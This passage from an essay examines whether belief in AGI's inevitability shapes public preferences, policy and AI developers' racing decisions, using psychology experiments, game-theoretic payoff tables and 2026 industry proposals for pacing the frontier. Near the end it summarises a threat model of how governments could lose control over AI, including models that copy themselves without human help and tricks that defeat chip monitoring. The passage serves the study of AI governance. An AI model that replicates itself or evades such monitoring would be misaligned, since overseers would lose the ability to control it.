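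Elster opens his chapter with the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept what we can't change, courage to change what we can, and wisdom to know the difference. The wisdom is the difficult part because people seldom know for certain which things they can change. *Overly convenient clusters*, a LessWrong post about sour grapes, suggests that the fox might have reached the grapes with a ladder or a hook. One commenter proposes treating "I can't change this" as a claim that needs positive proof and regular challenge.

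Planning around AGI can be the right choice even without proof that AGI is inevitable. To use invented figures, suppose a foundation thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI can be prevented at all, and that if it can, a campaign would cut the chance of AGI by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that AGI would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time. The campaign would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8 percentage points. If the same money spent on safety research would reduce it by 2 points, the foundation should choose the research, considering only the risk of catastrophe and not the benefits of AGI.

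The campaign would become the better choice if the chance that AGI can be prevented rose above 25%. A foundation that has spent ten years on safety research, and hired only people who want to do it, may not notice if that happens. It would be more likely to notice if it wrote down its initial estimate of 10%, along with the events that would change it, such as two rival governments agreeing to inspect each other's data centres.

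## How expecting an outcome changes what people want

People who expect an outcome tend to want it. In 1975 Eiser and Eiser asked about 39 possible future events and found an average correlation of 0.54 between how likely people thought an event was and how desirable they found it. Some of this is probably wishful thinking, in which wanting something makes people expect it. Some may be anticipatory rationalization, in which expecting something makes people see it as better. A survey can't separate the two, but an experimenter can change what people expect and see whether what they want also changes. If it does, telling people that AGI is inevitable could make them like it more without giving them any reason to.

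### An election and a tuition rise

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Everyone read a prediction from a supposed group of experts said to have called the last four elections to within one point. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

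Republicans liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win, and the same was true of Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They also liked Bush more as his chances rose, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The 88 independents and other nonpartisans showed no significant shift.

The published test statistics give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The share of the variation that a factor explains, setting aside what the other factors explain, is

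η² = df₁F / (df₁F + df₂),

where F is the test statistic and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. For ratings of Gore, the forecast has F = 4.16 with 4 and 271 degrees of freedom, so it explains about 6%. Party has F = 86.77 with 2 and 271, which comes to about 39%. Reading that Gore would win made Republicans dislike the idea less, but their party still mattered far more than the forecast.

A poll lead also shows that a candidate is popular, which might itself persuade people. Nonpartisans should have been the easiest to persuade this way, but their preferences didn't change. To avoid this problem, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a tuition rise or cut, either very large or small. The more likely a large change seemed, the more desirable students rated it, even when it was a rise. Small changes produced no such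 pattern. This difference between large and small changes again explains about 6% of the variation.

The students' beliefs moved much less than the stated odds. When Kay and colleagues asked 183 other students how likely the change was, the average answers on a nine-point scale were 4.3 for those who had read 20%, 4.6 for 50% and 6.0 for 80%. A real change in belief might therefore have a larger effect than the experiment measured. Experimenters also can't assume that people believe a forecast just because they have read it.

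In both experiments, people's preferences shifted only when they cared about the result. Kay and colleagues think this explains why William and Claire McGuire had earlier failed to find such shifts when they asked students about events such as more expensive sports tickets. If they are right, forecasts about AGI would change the wishes of people with a lot at stake, such as engineers and investors, more than those of people who rarely think about it.

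### Certain or only very likely

Psychologists have also found the opposite reaction, called reactance, in which people value a freedom more because it is threatened. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift.

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that how people react to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They had 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

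Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the first group did (β = 0.26, p = 0.04), while those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably (β = −0.18, p = 0.06). Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40).

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain to pass said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject it said that it mattered more, with no detectable difference between those told the chance of rejection was quite small and those told it was reasonable. Other participants read the same material about India, and their attitudes hardly varied. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people took the lack of opposition to a ban that was certain to pass as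 a sign that it was a good idea, because readers could have drawn the same inference about India.

These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, where an 80% chance seemed to make people more accepting. One possible explanation is that Kay and colleagues had no group that read no forecast. Students liked a large tuition rise better at 80% than at 20%, but students at 80% may still have liked it less than if they had read nothing. Another is that a driving law forbids something people do, whereas a new president or a larger bill doesn't directly forbid anything. The two papers alone aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

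People often treat "inevitable" as slightly stronger than "very likely". If Laurin and colleagues are right, someone who hears that AGI is certain may come to accept it, while someone who hears that it is 95% likely may oppose it more than if they had heard nothing. A forecaster who rounds 95% up to "inevitable" could therefore lead people to accept AGI when they would otherwise have opposed it.

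Whether this applies to AGI depends partly on whether people think it would take something away from them, such as paid work. A legal limit on training runs is more like the driving laws than AGI is. By the same reasoning, AI developers would resent such a limit most while it might not pass, and less once it was certain to. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize even when they are certain, such as a government announcement that it will arrange all marriages. People who think AGI might kill them could well react to it the same way.

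### After a change takes effect

Kristin Laurin later studied real changes by surveying people shortly before and after they happened. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) covers three: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's ban on smoking in places such as restaurant patios, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People had known about all three for weeks or longer, so any jump in their attitudes when the change arrived would be in addition to whatever effect expecting it had already had.

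Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the bottle ban and 50 in the following week, and the second group viewed it more favourably, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. For the smoking ban, 127 smokers answered two days before it began and 121 two days after, and all of them had reported their smoking in an earlier survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* explains that those who answered after the ban remembered smoking less in the affected places than they had originally reported, which would make the ban seem less of a loss.

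The third study followed 621 Americans from December 2016 until just after Trump's inauguration. Nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative. The shift also appeared among those who said they had learned nothing new about him and among those who disapproved of how he handled the inauguration.

Laurin proposes that a change becomes psychologically real on the day it takes effect, and that people who can no longer alter it adjust their feelings about it instead. The smoking result is probably the hardest to explain as people finding the change better than they expected, because finding a ban tolerable doesn't change how much anyone smoked before it. But smokers may also have become less willing to admit to something that had just become illegal. None of the three studies could randomly assign people to live under the change. The shift may also not last. Gallup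 measured Trump's approval at 45% when he took office and below 40% by the end of March.

Pacific Standard adds that Obamacare was widely unpopular until it took effect. The timing doesn't quite fit. The law's main provisions took effect in 2014, but supporters didn't consistently outnumber opponents in polls by the health research group KFF until 2017, when Congress was trying to repeal it. Reactance may explain the shift in opinion better than rationalization does, because people were then at risk of losing something they had.

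If approval does jump once an outcome takes effect, opposition to AGI might soften soon after somebody builds it, when the decision would be hardest to reverse. But AGI may not have a clear starting date like an inauguration day, because AI has been arriving in stages and experts may disagree about when it became AGI.

### Situations people cannot leave

Nobody could avoid AGI by moving to another country, so experiments on systems that people can't leave are relevant. Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay report three in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010). The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one in which 28 Canadian women read either that emigrating would become easier or that it would become harder. They then read about gender inequality in Canada, including a 20% gap in starting salaries.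 Those who had read that emigrating would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a problem with the country's system. Another experiment found a similar effect for students and their university.

People may also recommend to others what they can't change about themselves. In *The Way I Am Is the Way You Ought to Be* (2013), Laurin, David Kille and Richard Eibach studied people who were single or in a relationship. In two of their four studies, people who thought their status was stable were more likely to treat it as the ideal for everyone. In the other two, perceived stability affected how people judged others in situations where relationship status should hardly matter. An engineer who has accepted AGI might similarly urge it on other people, but research on relationship status is only distant evidence for that.

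Laurin's laboratory, the Magic Lab, reports in *Rationalization* that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it. This fits Colburn's account of adaptive preferences, in which the real explanation for a preference must be hidden from the person who holds it. Telling people about these experiments might therefore weaken the effect.

### How far to trust the experiments

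Most of the samples were small. With n₁ and n₂ people in two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual significance level is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Emigration from Canada | 14 | 1.1 |
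| Tuition | About 17 | 1.0 |
| Speed limits | About 25 | 0.8 |
| Phones while driving | About 32 | 0.7 |
| Bottle ban | 29 and 50 | 0.7 |
| Smoking ban | 127 and 121 | 0.4 |

The calculation treats each study as a comparison of two groups. Some of the published analyses pooled groups or used earlier answers, which would have made effects easier to detect. Even so, a small study can usually reach statistical significance only if chance exaggerates the effect, so the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones. Several of the results were also close to the cut-off of p = 0.05.

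Much of this work draws on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the society they live in as fair and legitimate. The theory has a mixed record in later tests:

- *Threat.* The theory predicts that people whose society comes under criticism will defend it, for example by blaming those who do badly in it. Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, preregistered two experiments based on a 2005 study by Kay and others, and neither showed the predicted effects. *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* likewise found no effect in two studies.
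- *Disadvantage.* Laurin suggested that the poor might be the most motivated to defend a system because they find it hardest to leave. Mark Brandt (2013) tested a related claim, from *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system*, that disadvantaged people see the system as more legitimate. Using surveys from many years and countries, Brandt found that the average effect was mostly near zero or in the opposite direction.
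- *Shopping.* Cutright, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *When Your World Must Be Defended*, linked the theory to the products people choose. When another team repeated one of the experiments with 497 people choosing between T-shirts, the predicted effect did not appear (p = 0.82).
- *Environmental messages.* The title of *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarizes its attempt to repeat a study of messages that appeal to people's attachment to the system.

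These failures are good reason to doubt that people generally defend whatever system they live in. They are weaker evidence against anticipatory rationalization, because none of the tests repeated the election, tuition or driving experiments. People could adjust their wishes to their expectations to avoid disappointment, without any urge to defend society. It seems likely that some people sometimes do this, but the claim that it has a large effect on views of AGI would need much better evidence.

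### Forecasts and messages about AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date for human-level AI changes people's attitudes. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their March 2024 survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated how much this worried them, and gave their views on policies including limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

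Reading the forecasts barely changed people's policy preferences. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable than the other dates. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.16 standard deviations, so it probably didn't miss a large effect.

Menon and Zhang's study provides limited evidence about how believing a forecast changes what people want, because the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. Menon and Zhang also varied the date while leaving open whether anyone could prevent the technology, and they didn't ask how desirable it would be. Their nearest measure of desirability is support for limits on automation, but people might oppose limits because they like automation or because they think limits won't work.

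The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages more closely related to inevitability. Its brief *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling people that AI isn't conscious and that humans are involved at every stage of building and using it. In focus groups and interviews, people who heard that AI isn't conscious stopped talking about it as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as something humans control.

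The survey experiments behind the brief covered 7,867 American adults in three waves. Each person read one of several short messages or none. Across the waves, the questions measured whether people thought AI could be biased, whether they supported regulation, whether they thought government, companies or society could reduce the bias, how much they cared about the issue, and whether they held misconceptions such as that AI can feel emotions. According to the FrameWorks Institute, two messages about human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%, but only one of these results was clearly significant.

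Participants were not asked whether AI is inevitable or whether they would rather do without it. The questions about reducing bias come closest, because they measure whether people think anyone can act. But people can be confident that a government can make AI fairer without being confident that it can stop AGI. The change in the focus groups is also a mixed success, because consciousness has little to do with whether people can control a system. Someone who stops worrying about AI after learning that it isn't conscious may feel more in control without good reason.

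### Expecting AI and opposing it

Polls can test the strongest version of the rationalization hypothesis, that people come to favour whatever they expect. In 2018 Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54%. Yet only 31% supported developing them, while 27% were opposed, and more people expected the result to be harmful than good.

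In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. During that period, ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of millions of people began using systems like it. If expecting AI or living with it were enough to make people like it, concern should have fallen.

A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true. People learned a lot about AI during those years, and bad news could have outweighed any tendency to rationalize. Expecting an outcome could also reduce opposition to it and still leave many people opposed. Suppose 60% of people who think AGI is coming are against it, but 65% of the same people would be against it if they thought it was avoidable. A poll would find a clear majority opposed but wouldn't detect the five-point reduction. Similarly, the forecast in the election experiment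 had a small effect, while the difference between the parties was large.

Pollsters could check whether people who think AGI is more likely also oppose it less. That correlation wouldn't show that expecting AGI reduces opposition, since enthusiasts may expect AGI because they want it. Kay and colleagues ran experiments because of this problem.

### Testing inevitability directly

A direct test would have to separate how likely AGI seems from whether anyone could prevent it. People could read one of four articles:

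| | Governments could prevent AGI but won't | Governments could not prevent AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is 90% likely | Article 1 | Article 2 |
| AGI is certain | Article 3 | Article 4 |

A fifth group would read nothing about AGI's prospects. The rows should differ if likelihood changes what people want, and the columns should differ if a sense of powerlessness does. Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that, compared with this fifth group, people who read that AGI has a 90% chance would like it less and people who read that it is certain would like it more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 7,800 altogether, which is about the size of FrameWorks' three waves combined.

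The questions should cover how good or bad AGI would be, whether people would want a joint limit on AI if it worked, and whether they think it would work. Researchers need to ask the last two separately because someone may oppose a limit they expect to fail while still wishing it could succeed. They could also adapt Colburn's test by explaining at the end that experts disagree about whether governments can prevent AGI, then checking whose approval declines.

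Since people often don't believe what they read, the researchers should also measure belief. Let B be the average probability of AGI that a group states after reading its article and D its average rating of how desirable AGI is. The effect of belief is then roughly

(D₂ − D₁) / (B₂ − B₁).

Suppose, with invented figures, that readers put the chance of AGI at 65% after an article claiming 90%, and at 55% after one claiming 50%, and that the two groups' ratings of how much they want AGI differ by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect looks tiny, but at 0.1 points for every ten percentage points of belief, a person who went from 20% to 90% would change their rating by 0.7. This assumes that the effect is the same at every level of belief, which would be wrong if becoming certain has an effect of its own. It also assumes that the articles change what readers want only by changing how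 likely they think AGI is. A reader who learns that nobody can stop AGI may also infer that few sensible people are trying to, so every version should describe the same amount of opposition.

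## How belief in inevitability affects companies and governments

The belief that AGI is inevitable can change what companies and governments do even if it doesn't make anyone like AGI more. Officials tend to drop options they expect to fail, so a measure that might have worked may never come to a vote. Developers who expect their rivals to continue have less reason to wait, so the belief can also help bring AGI about.

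### The Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, published by Rachel Leach in March 2026, analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped passages from the hearings by theme to find ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies promote American values by building it.

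The transcripts suggest that senators held these ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the senators got them from the witnesses. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image, but he can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony, because he spoke at the first hearing and Dally spoke at the third. Dally's point applies mainly to AI that already exists. Nobody can recall published software, but a government might still stop a company from training a more powerful model.

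At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI contrasted two ways a company could develop AI, and didn't include the option of not developing it. The company could give society time to come to grips with the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, raised the idea of a pause at the second hearing. Two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few people to enforce them. This is an odd reason for a senator to give, because Congress could have written the rules. His prediction was partly a decision, since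 it concerned the behaviour of a group he belonged to.

Even if Leach is right that a belief in inevitability lay behind this prediction, the belief at most led Blumenthal to give up on a pause. He still tried to regulate AI in other ways. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models.

Leach also finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI inevitable and yet so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that somebody would build AI whatever Congress did, and that American rules would affect only who built it. AI would then be unavoidable for the United States acting alone, but not necessarily for the United States and China acting together.

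### Essays by AI executives

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled individual sentences in 14 texts by the attitude to technology they expressed. Seven AI executives and investors had published the texts between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the texts combined the promise of a much better or even utopian future with the idea that technology is the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Sentences that openly contradicted such ideas were extremely rare. Because the label for the second idea doesn't require inevitability, some of the ten texts may call technology important without calling it inevitable.

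*The Compulsory Imaginary* examines two 2024 essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman sums up decades of research in the words "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose that approach over others and funded it. According to the study, neither essay mentions the possibility of developing AGI more slowly or under different institutions.

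The two studies seem to disagree about Amodei's essay. *The Compulsory Imaginary* says the essay makes AGI look like the natural next step in history, while Pérez-Urbina places it in a milder category of optimism, whose holders partly dispute the idea that technology inevitably brings progress. Both readings could be right, because Amodei could take AGI's arrival for granted and still think its benefits depend on what people do.

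*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism in texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. It argues that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt that author's remedy. This stretches the word "determinism", because MIRI asks governments to build a global "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if it thought the outcome unavoidable.

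The same paper cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that such a belief could sustain itself because governments make promises about AI and invest in it, and then need the investments to pay off.

None of this research shows that the belief caused a policy. A close reading can establish what people wrote, but a government might have subsidized AI for jobs or military power even if nobody had called it inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* acknowledges that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers and recommends interviewing the people involved. A stronger test would be to send legislators' offices one of two briefings, identical except that one calls AGI inevitable, and compare how many offices in each group ask for more information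 about a joint limit.

### How AI safety researchers came to consider slowing down

Some of the best evidence that people dismissed an option without examining it comes from the AI safety community. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) described people who had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence. When this proved very hard, they still rejected the alternative of getting others not to build a dangerous one, because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace objected that researchers met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as a reason to stop thinking.

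Her first guess was that slowing AI down was "probably" right, but she wasn't sure, and she warned that she had seen only one corner of a large community. But she had spent months asking people for their reasons, so her account is more informative than an organization's failure to mention prevention on its website.

People raised several serious objections with her. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. He also worried about losing the goodwill of AI researchers. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and businesses like new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

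Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that people outside the safety community could campaign for a slowdown if its members feared losing friends. She thought even a one-year delay was worthwhile, because politics and public opinion can change quickly. She noticed that people often treated a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also guessed that persuading ten leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

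The community's strategy changed soon afterwards. The open letter that Bengio and Russell signed appeared three months after Grace's essay, and within days Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. MIRI, which had worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI safe, moved towards campaigning for a halt. The essay probably contributed only a little to this change, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before it and released GPT-4 the following March. These releases made the danger seem closer and politicians more willing to listen. They didn't address Alexander's objection about reckless developers, but many people who had set aside the idea of slowing down now thought it worth trying.

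### A belief that makes itself true

Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows what each choice is worth to the developer making it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. As with the government considering a treaty, holding back is better for the developer when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which again means p must be above two-thirds.

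If two developers each put p, the chance that the other will hold back, at 60%, both will race. Each gets a payoff of 2 and sees its pessimism confirmed. If they had put p at 70%, both would have held back, received 4 each and seen their optimism confirmed. A belief like this is self-fulfilling because it leads people to act in ways that make it true. Fisher and Severini thought a belief in AGI's inevitability could start a race in this way. A respected forecaster who announces that nobody will ever hold back could lead both developers to race without telling them anything new about AI.

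Restraint is harder when there are more developers. Suppose restraint fails if even one developer races, and each rival independently holds back with probability q. A developer with four rivals then needs the probability that all of them hold back, q⁴, to be above two-thirds, so it has to be about 90% sure that each one will.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, it exceeds the 4 for joint restraint. No value of p is then high enough to justify restraint, as with a government that would rather win alone. Both developers race whatever they believe about each other, and each ends up with 2. A law that fined a lone racer more than 1 would bring the payoff for racing alone back below 4, and beliefs would matter again.

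The change is gradual. If racing alone is worth R, a developer needs p above 2 / (6 − R), which is 80% when R is 3.5 and 100% when R reaches 4.

### Which game AI developers are playing

Grace suggests that the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. In her version, building powerful AI costs 1, and a lone builder takes 10 from a rival who didn't build. But if anyone builds, there is a chance d that both developers lose 10 in a catastrophe. A lone builder therefore gains, on average,

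10(1 − d) − 10d − 1,

which is positive only if d is below 45%. If the rival is building anyway, building is the better choice as long as d is below 90%. So both developers should race when d is under 45%, do whatever the other does when it is between 45% and 90%, and refuse to build when it is higher.

These payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. A developer with that estimate and those values would be close to the border between the two games and could easily mistake one for the other.

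The companies' conduct in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited the decision in a public statement in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that doubted its rivals would have reason to drop such commitments in either game, and in the game with a payoff of 5 it would have reason to do so even if it trusted them.

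By the autumn both leading companies were asking for joint restraint. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

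Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In 2023, the only choice Altman had offered senators was how to release powerful AI.

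Developers' complaint that they do not know what others are doing is consistent with the game in which belief matters, where a developer would hold back if it were confident enough that its rivals would too. But a developer that intended to race regardless could make the same complaint, because it would also gain if its rivals held back.

Sceptics who doubt that Anthropic sincerely wants a slowdown find their best evidence in its conduct. Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company could check the original date, and that Anthropic had released new models in September and November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called for the slowdown while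 METR was still conducting the review that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until the others agree.

The two games would have different outcomes if every leading developer stopped, could verify that the others had stopped, and faced no penalty for restarting. All of them would stay stopped in the game with a payoff of 3, but at least one would restart in the game with a payoff of 5. Nobody has tried this, so the events of 2026 don't show which game better describes the developers' situation.

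The companies' proposals differ in how they would be enforced. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison, notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and names no verifier and no penalty. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties could block a model's training or release. An agreement without penalties might be enough in the first game if the developers trusted it. A law with large enough penalties could work in both games, which is a reason to prefer a law while nobody knows which game the developers are in.

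### Measuring restraint

Developers can rely on each other's restraint only if they can tell when somebody is racing. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

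IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives the numbers. Loss is the same measure on another scale, and lower loss means better prediction. The capability score combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

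A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. A developer could therefore obey the limit and keep racing through reinforcement learning. Suppose a company is 80% sure that its rival will obey the limit, but thinks there is a 25% chance that an obedient rival is still racing this way. The company is then 60% sure (0.8 × 0.75) that its rival is holding back. That is too little confidence to make holding back worthwhile in the first game.

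Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies. The combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would take longer to agree on, and developers will keep building while they wait.

### Handing the lead to someone less careful

Alexander's objection is the strongest defence of racing. If a careful developer expects a careless one to build AGI anyway, the value of holding back alone could be far below the 0 shown in the table.

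Amodei defends Anthropic's participation as part of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. The argument therefore supports having careful companies in the industry more than having them lead it.

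Even a careful developer may be wrong to race against a careless one. Grace built a simple model in which the rival spends nothing on safety and half of a developer's safety work also benefits the rival. With a 7% chance that unsafe AI causes doom, and the other values she chose, the careful developer did best by putting everything into safety and giving up its chance of winning. The rival's AI was then half as safe as it could be, and that gain in safety was worth more than the lost chance of being first. The result depends on the rival using the research, so a developer would have a better case for racing if it kept its methods secret or the rival ignored them.

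How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down depends on how much its rivals rely on its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

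If this is right, a developer that holds back alone loses less than many Americans assume. In the first game, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 would mean a developer needs to be only 50% confident, rather than 67%, that the other will hold back too. But the estimate applies to a modest slowdown. During a halt of several years, Chinese companies would have time to catch up and could then continue on their own.

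### How restraint could become impossible

The belief that nobody can stop AGI may be false now but become true later. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett, the co-founder of Mechanize) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In terms of the definition at the start, he is asking what would raise the lowest probability of AGI that the main states could achieve by acting together. If that probability rose close to 1, AGI would be unavoidable even for them.

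He starts from a possible agreement in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and inspect each other. People could keep using existing models. He then identifies fifteen developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

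| Reversing it | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Chips too widely spread to track; many new chip factories; training spread across small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; a more divided or hostile world |
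| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. So once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to another state that all of them are gone.

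More efficient training methods would gradually defeat the limit even without a dangerous model. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that needs N chips today will need only n chips after

ln(N / n) / ln g

years. Peter Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would then take 100 after 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one, even if chips didn't improve. This is why he thinks that governments would have to restrict some research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

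Fixed compute thresholds for AI oversight already look dated. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10²⁶ computing operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, many with much less. A threshold at that level would miss most of a leading company's new models.

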